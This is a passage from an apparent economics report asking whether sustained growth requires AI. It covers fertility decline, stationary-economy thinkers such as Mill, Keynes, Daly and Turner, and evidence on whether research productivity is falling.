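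In an interview with Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*, Fernández-Villaverde names several causes of falling fertility: changing social norms, service jobs that give women more independence, longer education and expensive housing. Governments can build houses, but few would want to reverse women's independence. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026), he attributes the decline to modernity, which he says makes it cheap to have no children and more expensive to have a third. He expects fertility to keep falling for another 20 to 30 years.

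A modest increase in fertility would still be worth having. At the current US rate of 1.57 births per woman, a population without migration eventually halves about every 71 years, compared with about every 122 years at 1.77. If the whole world made that change, Hanson's rule implies about 15 more years' worth of innovation during the decline. But children born today won't be doing research for 25 or 30 years, and until then they need teachers and their parents' time.

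### Longer working lives

Since 1950 the share of Americans in work has risen from about 55% to 62%, mainly because more women took jobs. Later retirement could raise it further. If careers lasted 45 years instead of 40, and the same number of people started work each year, the workforce would eventually grow by 12.5%. Income per person could rise by about as much without any new ideas. The number of researchers would also grow by 12.5%, but by Jones's rule their extra ideas would add only about 4% to income per person.

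The case for longer careers assumes that people are as productive in their last five years of work as in the rest of their careers, which is optimistic for physically demanding jobs. Firms can also replace some missing young workers with labor-saving machines. Longer careers would help most with pensions and labor shortages, and much less with the supply of ideas. Careers can't keep lengthening unless people also stay healthy for longer.

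### Why most of these gains are temporary

The strongest reply to all this comes from Jones's breakdown of the 2% a year by which US income per person has grown since the 1950s:

| Source of growth | Percentage points a year | Can it last? |
|---|---|---|
| More schooling | 0.5 | No, people can't spend their whole lives in school |
| Larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No, the share cannot exceed 100% |
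| Better use of talent | 0.3 | No, it ends when everyone is in the right job |
| Larger share of people in research | 0.7 | No, the share cannot exceed 100% |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Yes, as long as the population grows |

About 85% of past growth came from temporary sources. One of these, the rise in schooling, may already have ended. Americans born in the 1880s averaged about 7 years of schooling and those born in the 1970s almost 14, but the average has hardly risen for those born later.

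Most of the remedies above would extend one of the temporary sources of growth. Recruiting more women or increasing funding raises the share of people who do research, and longer careers raise the share who work. These are level effects, which do not raise the long-run growth rate. Only more births would affect the last row of the table.

Jones thinks that better researchers could not make up for a lack of more researchers. Twenty years of education makes a scientist more productive, but the same 20 years doesn't make the next generation more productive than the last. For quality to keep growing, children whose parents had twice as much knowledge and skill would have to learn twice as much per hour at school. Jones sees essentially no evidence that they do.

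He is also cautious about AI. Steam engines, electricity and semiconductors automated much work without lifting US growth above its usual 2%, and he suggests that AI may likewise only postpone a slowdown. AI that only helped human scientists could be another temporary source of growth.

### How long a temporary gain could last

A temporary gain may be enough if it lasts for several generations. Suppose the number of researchers grows by 4% a year until there are ten times as many as today. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) gives a similar rate, 4.2% a year, for past growth in research effort.

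1. After t years, the number of researchers has multiplied by e^(0.04t).
2. It reaches ten times its starting level when t = ln(10)/0.04 = 2.303/0.04, or about 58 years.
3. With Jones's exponent of 1/3, technology grows by 4%/3 = 1.33% a year throughout.
4. By the end, technology has raised income per person by a factor of 10^(1/3), or about 2.15.

The world would then have nearly 100 million researchers, a little over 1% of today's population. If their number stopped growing at that point, technology growth would take another 25 years to fall by half, to 0.67% a year.

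Raising the share of people in research would sustain growth for less time if the population were shrinking. If population fell by 1% a year, the share would have to rise by 5% a year to keep the number of researchers growing at 4%. A tenfold rise in the share would then sustain that growth for 46 years instead of 58, and income would rise by a factor of about 1.85.

Finding ten times as many researchers would also be hard. Jones's most optimistic figure for developing countries is a sevenfold increase, enough for about 49 years, and his lower figure is a threefold increase, enough for only 27. If women also became inventors at the same rate as men, the number of US inventors would rise by about 70%. A similar gain worldwide could bring the sevenfold increase above tenfold, but not the threefold one. Research employment growth in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, has slowed from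 4.1% a year before 2003 to 2.8% after.

The exponent is uncertain too. Jones cites studies of immigrants and refugees that imply values between 0.7 and 1.3 instead of 1/3, which would make extra researchers far more valuable. But he suspects those studies count some activity that merely moved from one region to another.

Even so, Jones's reply shows that recruitment cannot sustain growth forever, not that growth must end soon. In this example, growth is slower than the 2% Americans are used to, but incomes still double, and people have another two generations to build advanced AI or start having more children.

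### What "only AI" means

If "only AI can sustain progress" means that nothing else works, it is probably false for the next half century, since recruiting researchers in developing countries could by itself provide several decades of growth. The claim is more plausible over centuries. If ideas keep getting harder to find, lasting growth needs either a growing population or machines that do research, and governments have not found a reliable way to raise birth rates even to replacement level.

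The claim that civilization needs AI can also mean that AI is the cheapest remedy. Training a scientist takes more than 20 years, while copying software takes almost no time, so the claim is plausible for AI that can do a scientist's work. But copies still need computers and electricity, and some alternatives, such as mentoring talented children, may cost very little. Ranking the remedies by cost requires knowing what an additional discovery would cost under each one.

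Finally, the claim that civilization needs AI can mean that AI is sufficient, so other reforms hardly matter. That is true only if a shortage of researchers is the obstacle to growth. If the obstacle is slow approval or firms that fail to adopt better methods, many of the same reforms would still be needed even with advanced AI.

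## The case that slow growth or a stationary economy would be acceptable

A society that could live well without growth would have less need for AI or any other remedy for a shortage of researchers. Since the 1840s, some economists have argued that rich societies could live well without it. Some welcome an end to growth because they think rich countries already produce enough, or more than the planet can bear. Others would prefer faster growth but think slow growth is acceptable if it results from things people value more, such as smaller families.

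### Four meanings of "stationary"

The stationary state is an old term for an economy whose population and capital stock no longer grow. In debates about growth, "stationary" can mean any of four things:

- **Constant population:** births and deaths balance.
- **Constant income per person:** if this lasts, it is stagnation.
- **Constant resource use:** the economy takes in no more materials and energy each year than the year before.
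- **An end to discovery:** people stop finding new ideas.

A constant population, constant resource use, constant income and an end to discovery can each happen without the others. A constant population can keep making discoveries. A country can hold its resource use constant and get richer by making better things from the same amount of steel. Income can stay constant while discovery continues if people use every gain in productivity to work less. Hanson's innovation pause is an end to discovery, so a defense of constant population or constant resource use does not address his argument.

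### Writers who welcome an end to growth

#### Mill's stationary state

John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy* (1848), thought the stationary state would be "a very considerable improvement on our present condition." Earlier economists had dreaded it. Adam Smith assumed that most people would be badly off in it, and J. R. McCulloch measured prosperity by how fast wealth increased.

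Mill's economic reason came from Thomas Malthus. Earlier writers assumed that population would always increase, so capital had to increase too or workers would sink into poverty. But if people limit the size of their families, wages can hold up without growth. Mill thought people in a stationary economy would be quite likely to do this, because everyone could see that a new worker would find a job only by taking someone else's place.

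He also disliked a life spent "struggling to get on." He argued that people who are already rich gain little from doubling their spending except a display of wealth. He thought the most advanced countries needed a better distribution of wealth instead, and suggested limiting how much anyone could inherit. He feared that an ever larger population would leave no solitude and no wild land.

Mill expected moral and social progress to continue in a stationary economy, and probably to speed up once people stopped worrying about getting ahead. Industry could keep improving too, but inventions would shorten the working day instead of adding to wealth. He doubted that they had yet shortened it for anyone. In models where ideas get harder to find, working hours could still fall this way, but more slowly. In the earlier example with a constant population and β = 3, technology improves by 59% in a century.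 If output per hour rose by the same amount, people could produce in about 25 hours what now takes them 40.

John Stuart Mill made two exceptions to his case for a stationary economy. Poor countries still needed more production, and no country could safely fall far behind its neighbors. The second exception is a problem for his argument, because it gives every country a reason to keep growing until its rivals stop.

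His standard for "enough" also looks too low now. He thought the richest countries of his day produced enough, but they had neither antibiotics nor electric light. A stationary Britain might still have helped to develop both, but they would probably have come later because fewer people would have been looking.

#### Keynes on the end of the economic problem

John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, treated growth as a task that people could complete. He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, which implies growth of 1.4% to 2.1% a year. Without important wars or an important increase in population, he expected that the struggle for subsistence would then be over or nearly over, and that three hours of work a day would be enough.

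Keynes's argument depends on distinguishing absolute needs from relative ones. We feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever other people have. We feel relative needs only because satisfying them puts us above other people. Relative needs may be endless, but Keynes thought people could satisfy the absolute ones and would then turn to other things. He feared that this change would cause a general "nervous breakdown" among people brought up to strive.

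He also wrote that people would have to go on tolerating avarice for at least another hundred years, because only avarice could lead them out of economic necessity. Even after that, he thought it would be reasonable to seek wealth for others who still lacked it. He was therefore arguing that growth was still needed in his own century but would not be needed forever.

Keynes's income forecast has done well for the United States, since growth of 2% a year for a century multiplies income by about seven. His forecast of leisure has done badly, since hardly anyone with a full-time job works as little as 15 hours a week. The economist Kaushik Basu, in Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, judges that Keynes was very wrong about this. Perhaps relative needs are stronger than Keynes thought. But some absolute needs also remain unmet, and more income would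 not meet them without new knowledge. A person with an incurable cancer, for example, needs a treatment that no one has discovered yet. By 1937 Keynes was more worried, and warned that a declining population could weaken the demand for investment.

#### Daly's steady-state economy

Herman Daly, an ecological economist, added a limit on resources to Mill's constant population and capital. Daly (1990), in *Toward Some Operational Principles of Sustainable Development*, separated growth, an increase in the economy's physical size, from development, an improvement in its quality. The economy is part of an ecosystem that does not get any bigger, so he concluded that growth must end but development need not. He proposed three rules:

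1. Harvest renewable resources, such as fish and timber, no faster than they regenerate.
2. Emit waste no faster than ecosystems can absorb it.
3. Use up nonrenewable resources, such as oil, no faster than people create renewable substitutes.

Under the third rule, the owner of an oil well would spend part of the proceeds and invest the rest in a renewable substitute. By the time the oil runs out, the substitute should yield as much each year as the owner has been spending. Suppose the well earns $100 a year for 20 years and the substitute returns 5% a year.

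- If the owner invests S each year and reinvests the returns, the fund after 20 years is S × (1.05^20 − 1)/0.05.
- Its annual yield is 5% of that, or S × (1.05^20 − 1).
- The yield must equal the spending, 100 − S, so S = 100/1.05^20, or about $38.

The owner can spend $62 a year forever. If the substitute returned only 2%, the owner would have to invest $67 and could spend $33.

Many economists expect machines and know-how to make up for scarce resources. Daly replied that machines mostly work with resources rather than replace them, and that twice as many saws won't build a house from half the lumber. That is true of a given house, but people can also design one that needs less lumber. It is therefore crucial how far better ideas can stretch the same materials, and Daly was unsure. In *A Steady-State Economy* (2008), a later paper for a UK government advisory body, he wanted to push such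 improvements as far as they would go, but he doubted that they could raise GDP forever, because even information technology needs a lot of physical equipment.

Durable goods are an example of what he meant. A country with 1,000 cars that last 10 years must build 100 a year to replace them. If cars last 20 years, it needs to build only 50, so people get the same service from half the production. GDP could fall without anyone being worse off.

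Daly went further and claimed that growth in rich countries already does more harm than good. He cited alternative measures of welfare in support, but conceded that it is hard to be sure, because national accounts add costs and benefits together. The claim needs better evidence, but his three rules don't depend on it, since they only require people to stop depleting nature.

Poor countries are a difficulty for this case. Daly agreed that growth still makes them better off if its gains are reasonably shared, and in 1990 he had admitted that poverty would be much harder to fight without growth. He wanted rich countries to leave more resources for poor ones and to share knowledge freely. He noted that the World Bank recommended nearly the opposite, with rich countries growing fast to provide markets and capital for poor ones. Inside each country, he proposed a minimum and a maximum income, with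 the maximum initially about 100 times the minimum. Poor countries also use the discoveries that rich countries make. Shorter patents, which Daly favored, would spread existing discoveries faster, but someone would have to pay for the research that patents now reward.

Pensions and debts are a problem for a stationary economy. A population that has stopped growing has more retirees per worker, so it needs higher taxes, later retirement or smaller pensions. Daly accepted this and did not consider it a crisis. Debt may be harder to deal with. Ignoring inflation, a government that owes a year's GDP can borrow another 2% of GDP every year without raising its debt ratio if the economy grows by 2%. Without growth, any borrowing raises the ratio. Daly expected the "enormous pyramid of debt" to shrink and called that healthy. But every debt is also somebody's savings, so a sudden shrinkage would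 hurt the retirees a steady state has to support.

#### Post-growth research

Daly's successors call their field post-growth. *Post-growth* (Kallis, Hickel, O'Neill and six co-authors, 2025), a review in The Lancet Planetary Health, describes the field's central idea as replacing the goal of higher GDP with that of human wellbeing within planetary limits. The review focuses mainly on high-income countries, where it reports growing doubts that further growth is sustainable, beneficial or even achievable.

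Kallis and Hickel summarize the review in *50 years after the limits to growth report*. They report that everyone in the world could have a decent standard of living with a fraction of today's resource use and output. They also report that in some models, under certain conditions, post-growth policies produce better social and climate outcomes than continued growth.

If the first finding is right, extreme poverty persists because of how the world uses its output, and ending it does not require more growth in rich countries. But a decent standard of living, as defined here, consists of things people already know how to provide, so the finding does not cover anything still to be discovered. The second finding comes from models, and someone would have to persuade real voters to meet its conditions. According to the Catalan site Sostenible, the review itself lists the politics of the transition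 and the relationship between rich and poor countries among the gaps in the research.

### Whether people stay tolerant without growth

Mill and Daly both rely on redistribution, which voters have to accept. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman doubts that voters would be so generous in a stagnant economy. He argues that rising living standards make people more tolerant, more committed to fairness and more attached to democracy, and that these attitudes weaken when most people stop getting ahead, even in countries that are already rich. He worries more about whether incomes are rising than about how high they are.

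Friedman's main example is the United States from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, when the median family's income barely rose faster than prices. Hostility to immigrants returned, the public turned against affirmative action, and white supremacist groups and private militias became more active. Much of this eased when ordinary incomes rose again in the late 1990s. He grants that each of these changes had other causes.

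The example does not quite fit a stationary economy, because US GDP kept growing during those two decades. Most of the gains went to a small part of the population, so the example is evidence about badly shared growth. Mill and Daly could say it supports their demand for better distribution. Friedman could answer that redistribution raises the majority's incomes only until incomes are equal, while growth can keep raising them.

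Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) provide more systematic evidence in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*. They asked 20,400 US residents whether one group's gains tend to come at another's expense. People whose families had moved up the income ranking over several generations were less likely to think so. Using a survey covering 72 countries, the researchers also found that people who had experienced faster growth in their first 20 years thought in less zero-sum terms. This result is still a correlation, but it is not just a contrast between rich and poor countries, because they accounted for differences between countries and birth years.

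This supports Friedman and Thiel's link between stagnation and zero-sum thinking, but the political consequences are more mixed than either suggests. In the US survey, people who thought in zero-sum terms wanted tighter limits on immigration, as Friedman would expect. But they also favored more redistribution, universal health care and affirmative action, although Friedman blames stagnation for turning Americans against affirmative action. A society without growth might therefore be less welcoming to foreigners but more willing to tax the rich, as Mill and Daly would require. None of this establishes the much stronger claim that stagnation makes a catastrophe more likely.

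### Writers who find slower growth tolerable

#### Vollrath on the price of success

Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, does not want growth to stop. His book *Fully Grown* explains why US income per person grew by 2.25% a year in the second half of the 20th century but by only about 1% a year in the first two decades of the 21st. His subtitle calls the economy "stagnant," though this report would call the change a slowdown. Inside Story objects to "stagnant" because income per person still rose by 22% between 2000 and 2018, compared with 58% in the previous 18 years.

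The economist Matt Clancy, in *Maybe There is No Technological Slowdown*, sets out how Vollrath divides up the lost 1.25 percentage points:

| Cause of slower growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| Slower growth in human capital | 0.80 |
| Shift of spending from goods to services | 0.20 |
| Fewer workers and firms replacing less productive ones | 0.15 |
| Fewer people moving to other regions | 0.10 |

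The human capital item covers the number of workers per person, which matters most, and their hours, age and education. The large baby boom generation raised the share of people in work when it grew up and lowered it when it began to retire. Vollrath (2020), in *Slow economic growth is a sign of success*, explains that families became smaller after the boom because women had better education, better jobs and reliable contraception.

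Services slow growth because customers often pay for a worker's time. A restaurant with half the staff gives worse service, while a laptop made by half as many workers can be just as good. Suppose productivity grows by 2% a year in goods and 0.5% in services. If the share of spending that goes to goods falls from 60% to 40%, overall productivity growth falls from 1.4% to 1.1%, even though neither industry has slowed. Vollrath counts this shift in spending as another success, because people could afford more services once goods became cheap.

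He also disputes the idea that regulation is to blame. He writes that, if anything, more regulation went with faster growth across US states and industries. That counts against Thiel's explanation, though not decisively, since governments may write more rules for industries that are already booming.

Critics accept only parts of the decomposition as good news. Inside Story notes that the share of working-age Americans in the workforce fell by more than four percentage points between 2000 and 2020, which is hard to call a success. Manhattan Institute's *'Fully Grown' Review* finds the book unconvincing on why productivity grows so slowly within many industries. The shift to services cannot explain that, because it changes only each industry's weight in the total.

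Vollrath asks what readers would give up to bring growth back to 4%. Destroying half of all goods would do it, because people would have to replace them, and taking away contraception might eventually do it too. Most people would refuse both. This shows that we should not reverse the causes of the slowdown, but not that the lost income is unimportant. Open Letters Review's *Fully Grown by Dietrich Vollrath* quotes him as putting that loss at about 25% of what Americans would otherwise earn. Clancy's *The slowdown we wanted* explains that slower growth is not good in itself and that other policies could still offset it. AI could be one way to do that. Vollrath's argument weakens the claim that something has gone wrong, but someone could accept all of it and still want AI to speed up growth.

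His book also covers just a few decades. A retiring generation lowers growth only until the share of people in work stabilizes, but a falling number of researchers could lower it for as long as the population shrinks.

#### Turner on gradual population decline

Adair Turner, a former head of Britain's financial regulator and of its Pensions Commission, thinks a slowly shrinking population would be good for people. In *The Case for Gradual Population Decline* (2025), he suggests that the best fertility rate may be between 1.6 and 1.9 births per woman. He expects a smaller population to make housing cheaper, because much of its price comes from competition for desirable places. He also expects workers to earn more as they become scarcer, as they did after the Black Death, and expects there to be more room for parks and wildlife.

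He argues that the usual warnings about pensions assume people will retire at the same age however long they live. In Britain, about half the projected rise in retirees per worker disappears if the retirement age goes up with life expectancy. Children also depend on workers, so a baby boom would make the burden heavier for about 20 years. The remaining rise in the number of retirees happens only once, and productivity growth has always covered such rises before. Since 1800, adults in rich countries have cut the share of their time spent working by at least 60%, while income per person has risen 15-fold. Turner (2014), in *Are ageing populations actually good news?*, had already argued that if aging left economies short of demand for decades, bad policy would be the cause.

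This answer works for slow growth but not for stagnation. The McKinsey Global Institute, which he cites, expects the ratio of people over 65 to people of working age to rise from about one-quarter to one-half by 2050 in the countries where fertility fell first. Not counting children, output per worker would have to grow by about 0.7% a year to keep income per person constant. If output per worker did not grow at all, people would have to work longer or live on less.

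Turner's case for a smaller population also relies partly on a forecast that AI will succeed. He expects machines to be able to do most human jobs eventually, and he argues that AI can speed up research as well as production. This makes his work awkward to cite as evidence that civilization can do without AI.

He has a reply on innovation that doesn't depend on AI. Between 1890 and 1945, a few thousand scientists, mostly in Europe and the United States, took nuclear physics from almost nothing to the atomic bomb. South Korea has had low fertility since the 1980s and still ranked first in a 2021 index of innovation. These examples show that a small number of people can do remarkable work, but not that the same number could keep doing it once the easier discoveries were gone. South Korea can also draw on ideas from the whole world.

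Turner accepts that fertility can fall too far. If South Korea stayed at 0.8 births per woman, it would eventually have 1.5 retirees per worker instead of 0.3. Again leaving children aside, each worker would support 2.5 people, including themselves, instead of 1.3, so output per worker would have to almost double to keep income per person constant.

### Why a shrinking population does not become stationary

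Even a slow population decline would not level off into Mill's stationary state unless fertility rose back to replacement. Turner calculates that a worldwide fertility rate of 1.75 would reduce the population by about 30% over the next century. The decline would be slower in that first century because of the large generations already born. After that, assuming 30-year generations and a replacement rate of 2.1, the population would halve every 114 years. From 8.2 billion people today, it would fall to about 5.7 billion after one century, 3.1 billion after two and 1.7 billion after three.

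The central point of *After the Spike*, by the economists Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, is that a shrinking population will not settle at 6 billion or 2 billion by itself. It will hold steady at any size only if birth rates return to replacement and stay there. In the Clearer Thinking interview *How much does global population decline matter?* (2025), Spears said that lifetime birth rates have fallen below 1.9 in 26 countries and have not returned to two in any of them. Turner doesn't expect a recovery either, since he thinks even effective policies will leave rates between 1.5 and 1.9.

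Spears and Geruso want the population to stabilize rather than grow endlessly, and they decline to name an ideal size. Their position is much closer to Mill's than Turner's is. Their main reason for wanting stabilization, which is also the idea behind Jones's models, is that people make discoveries that benefit everyone else. Pensions worry them less. Spears said in the Clearer Thinking interview that the average age in the United States rose by nine years in the last 75 and should rise by only seven in the next 75.

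His second reason was fixed costs. His mother had a rare cancer, and the family had to drive to a larger city to find a specialist. A hospital can afford such a specialist only if enough other people have the same disease. With a smaller population, fewer people would look for cures, and each rare disease would have fewer patients to justify the cost of finding a cure. Higher incomes might make up for some of the missing patients, but only while incomes keep rising.

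Spears and Geruso also ask whether it is better for more good lives to exist. Someone who thinks it makes no difference can still accept their argument about discoveries.

Population decline would help the climate less than it seems. Chappell (2025), in *Debate*, endorses the two economists' reply that countries must cut emissions within the next couple of decades, while population will start to fall much too late to help. Turner's argument is stronger on land use. To generate as much electricity per person as Europe uses, Bangladesh would have to cover 6–10% of its land with solar panels, and population growth would raise that share. A smaller population would ease the pressure on land, whether it then stabilized or kept shrinking.

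## Whether research productivity is really falling

The case for AI depends on the premise that each new idea takes more effort than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) supplied the best-known evidence in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which compared growth in several industries, in firms and in the whole US economy with the research effort behind it. They concluded that research productivity was falling sharply everywhere they looked.

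Other economists accept most of their numbers but not the conclusion that ideas are getting scarcer. If that conclusion is right, the world needs more researchers, human or artificial. But extra researchers may achieve less than people hope if ideas are as plentiful as ever and something else holds back growth.

### How Bloom and colleagues measured it

Research productivity is the growth rate of something that research improves, such as TFP or crop yields, divided by the effective number of researchers. The number of researchers is harder to measure, because laboratories buy equipment as well as hiring people. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average earnings of college graduates, which gives the number of skilled workers the money could have hired. This also accounts for differences in talent, as long as weaker researchers earn less.

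Computer chips are the best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. The paper measures the effort behind this growth by adding up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers.

1. Doubling every two years means continuous growth of ln(2)/2 ≈ 0.35, or 35% a year. They treat this rate as constant from 1971 to 2014.
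2. If the effective number of researchers was 1 in 1971, it was 18 in 2014.
3. Research productivity therefore fell from 35/1 = 35 to 35/18 ≈ 1.9, a factor of 18.
4. Spread over 43 years, that is ln(18)/43 ≈ 0.067, or nearly 7% a year. At that rate research productivity halves about every ten years.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. It drops to 8 if each firm's spending counts only in proportion to its share of semiconductor patents, and rises to 26 under a broader definition. For Intel alone it is 347, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth.

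The 2017 version of the paper includes these results:

| Case | Period | Research effort rose by a factor of | Research productivity fell by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18 | 18 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23 | 52 |
| Corn yields, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5.3 | 12 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9 | 5 |
| Heart disease, all publications | 1968–2011 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
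| Listed firms' sales | Three decades | 3.8 | 9.2 |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23 | 41 |

The results for crops depend heavily on what counts as research. Including research on pesticides and herbicides as well as seeds reduces the decline in research productivity for corn from a factor of 52 to a factor of 12. For cotton, it turns the decline into a rise of 1.3% a year, the only rise among the four crops.

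For medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress by new drugs and years of life saved instead of percentage growth, because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. However, this measure of productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, and if all cancer publications are counted instead of only clinical trials, productivity fell by a factor of only 1.2 over the whole period. Publications are also an imperfect measure of effort, since scientists can publish more papers without doing more research.

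The evidence from firms is weaker. It covers only publicly traded companies that reported research spending, and the main sample leaves out decades in which a company's sales shrank. Sales can change for many reasons besides new ideas, and firms tend to grow more slowly as they get older and larger.

The figure for the whole economy matters most for the stagnation argument. Research effort rose 23-fold while TFP growth fell by a factor of about 1.8, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. At that pace, research productivity halves every 13 years, and the country would have to double its research effort that often to keep growth constant. In a 2019 online appendix, Bloom and colleagues tried two other ways of adjusting for wages, which reduced the annual decline from about 5% to a little over 4%.

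"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses both the case studies and the national figure to test the models of Young and Peretto, in which research productivity can hold steady within each product line while the national figure falls. The case studies count against those models. It could also be that every existing technology is running out of improvements while people keep inventing new ones, as they did in going from steam to electricity to semiconductors. But growth from new technologies would show up in national TFP, and TFP growth has not kept pace with research.

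It is still possible that all the extra researchers are improving existing products while a constant number invent new ones as productively as before. Bloom and colleagues think this is unlikely because they see no reason why a growing population would use all its extra researchers to improve existing products.

### Ideas or percentages

In "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a percentage improvement. They admit that this definition is convenient and that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" The difference matters because productivity measured this way can fall while each person's output holds steady. In Crawford's example, a sales team's "productivity" halves even though its members close as many sales as ever.

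To find out how much of the decline comes from this definition, we can multiply research productivity by the level of technology, which turns the percentage gain per researcher into an absolute gain.

- **Chips:** between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21.5 times, a roughly 3-million-fold increase. Research productivity fell by a factor of 18, so the number of transistors added per researcher *rose* more than 150,000-fold.
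- **US economy:** at 1.5% a year, TFP rises by a factor of about 2.9 in 70 years. Research productivity fell by a factor of 41, so the absolute gain per researcher *fell* by a factor of about 14.

The definition therefore accounts for the entire decline in chips but only a small part of the decline in the economy. The parameter β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, supports the same conclusion. Bloom and colleagues estimate it by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the annual growth of technology. For chips that is 7/35 = 0.2, and for the economy it is about 3.4, close to the 3 that Jones uses. Chips have the lowest β of their cases with a clear decline. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because the industry added researchers so fast.

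A better title would not have weakened the forecast that economic growth will fade, since that forecast is also about percentage growth. The admission mainly rules out the more dramatic claim that scientists have little left to discover.

### Research that takes decades and wears out

The agricultural economists Alston and Pardey (2022) argue in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?* that Bloom and colleagues misunderstood how research raises output. Dividing this year's growth by this year's number of researchers assumes that research raises output immediately and permanently. But a new crop variety takes years to breed and more years to reach most fields, and then pests adapt to it or a better variety replaces it. The standard models of agricultural research spread its effects over 35 to 50 years, by the end of which they have fallen to zero.

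The delay is the less serious of the two problems. If the research force grows at a steady rate, a fixed delay makes it look too large by the same factor every year. That lowers measured research productivity but doesn't change its trend.

Obsolescence makes a bigger difference. Suppose farmers use 100 units of knowledge and 10% of it becomes obsolete every year. Researchers who add 10 units a year only keep the stock at 100, so productivity doesn't grow. If the number of researchers instead grows by 4% a year, the stock eventually grows by 4% a year too, and productivity grows at some fixed fraction of that rate. Productivity growth is then constant while the number of researchers keeps rising, so research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it falls by 4% a year, even though each researcher adds as much knowledge as before.

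This is a good objection to the claim that researchers are getting worse at finding ideas. But it is little reason to worry less about a shrinking research force, because Alston and Pardey conclude that constant research spending eventually leads to zero productivity growth. In their model, as in Jones's, lasting growth requires research to keep growing.

Alston and Pardey also measured the output of US wheat breeders directly. Farmers planted 33 named varieties in 1919 and 186 in 2019. About four new varieties a year entered use in the 1920s, 20–30 a year between 1985 and 2004, and about 70 a year by the mid-2010s. The number of breeding scientists has stayed near 200 since 1970, so each one now produces far more varieties. Alston and Pardey prefer to compare new varieties with the accumulated stock of past research. By that measure, productivity fell until the early 1990s, then leveled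 off, and has risen since about 2000.

A new crop variety is closer to an idea than a percentage increase in yield is, but varieties differ in value. Farmers also replace them sooner than they used to. The average age of wheat varieties in US fields fell from 16 years in 1960 to 9.3 in 2019, so some new varieties may only be making up for the faster turnover.

Alston and Pardey also cite a review of 492 studies that found the financial return on agricultural research is as high as ever. That fits their model, in which much research pays for itself by preventing losses. A wheat variety that resists a new fungus can be worth a lot of money even if it doesn't raise yields above last year's.

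### Scarce ideas or scarce growth

Growth per researcher can fall because researchers find fewer ideas or because each idea adds less to growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to separate these two causes. They used US patents to measure ideas and linked the patents to Census records of nearly all private employers from 1977 onward.

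Their data reproduce the original puzzle. Research spending roughly tripled after adjusting for inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. But patents per research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977 level.

Earlier researchers found a decline partly because they studied publicly traded companies. Fort and colleagues also find that these companies produce fewer patents per dollar of research spending than they once did. But patenting has moved to firms that such studies miss, and manufacturers' share of patents fell from more than 70% in the 1970s to 30% in the 2010s.

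Firms might be patenting more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues repeated the count with "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged around the PC and internet boom and then dropped, but ended above their starting level. Patenting also became more responsive to research spending. When a firm spent 10% more, its patents rose by about 2.5% in the late 1970s and by 4.6% in the 2010s.

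They then looked at the link between patents and growth. If a firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster over five years, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster in 1977–1982 and 3.7 points faster in 2012–2017. These are correlations, and part of the link may exist because successful firms patent more. The link between patents and growth in total sales was weaker but also showed no steady decline.

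The growth that disappeared had come from factors other than patents and hiring. These factors added 8 percentage points to patenting firms' sales growth between 2002 and 2007, then subtracted 3 points and 1 point over the next two five-year periods, while patents still added about 2 points in each. The years from 2007 to 2012 include the financial crisis, so some of the decline may be an ordinary slump. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may also have become better at keeping rivals from using their ideas, so each idea would now benefit fewer firms.

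#### What patents can't settle

Fort and colleagues count new patents per dollar, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher, so both can be right. Imagine an industry with 100 patents in which 10 researchers produce 10 new ones a year. The stock grows by 10%, or 1% per researcher. Later the industry has 400 patents and 20 researchers, who produce 30 new ones a year. Each researcher now produces 1.5 patents instead of 1, but the stock grows by only 7.5%, or less than 0.4% per researcher. Patents per researcher have risen by half, while percentage growth per researcher has fallen by more than 60%.

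Fort and colleagues acknowledge the difference. In Romer's model, the number of new ideas per researcher should rise in proportion to the stock of ideas, so even a 50% rise could be too small to keep percentage growth constant. They report that the growth rate of the total patent stock has risen over the period, with large swings. Research productivity in the original sense still fell unless that rate rose as much as research effort did. Their evidence counts strongly against the claim that researchers now produce fewer patentable inventions each, but it does not show that a fixed number of researchers could sustain steady growth.

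Patents also leave out many ideas, and a patent's value is uncertain. According to the magazine Asterisk, a 2025 draft of the same study found that the stock market value of the average patent had fallen. Asterisk's writer takes this as a sign that good ideas have become "harder to sell," but it could equally mean that the ideas are worth less.

Other research that Asterisk cites supports the first reading. National productivity is an average weighted by each firm's share of the market, so it can stall even while every firm improves. If one firm is twice as productive as another, average productivity drops by about 12% when the better firm's share falls from 70% to 50%. Ryan Decker and colleagues found in US data that firms' own productivity had grown about as fast as before, but less productive firms had gained market share.

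#### More effective research, shorter-lived results

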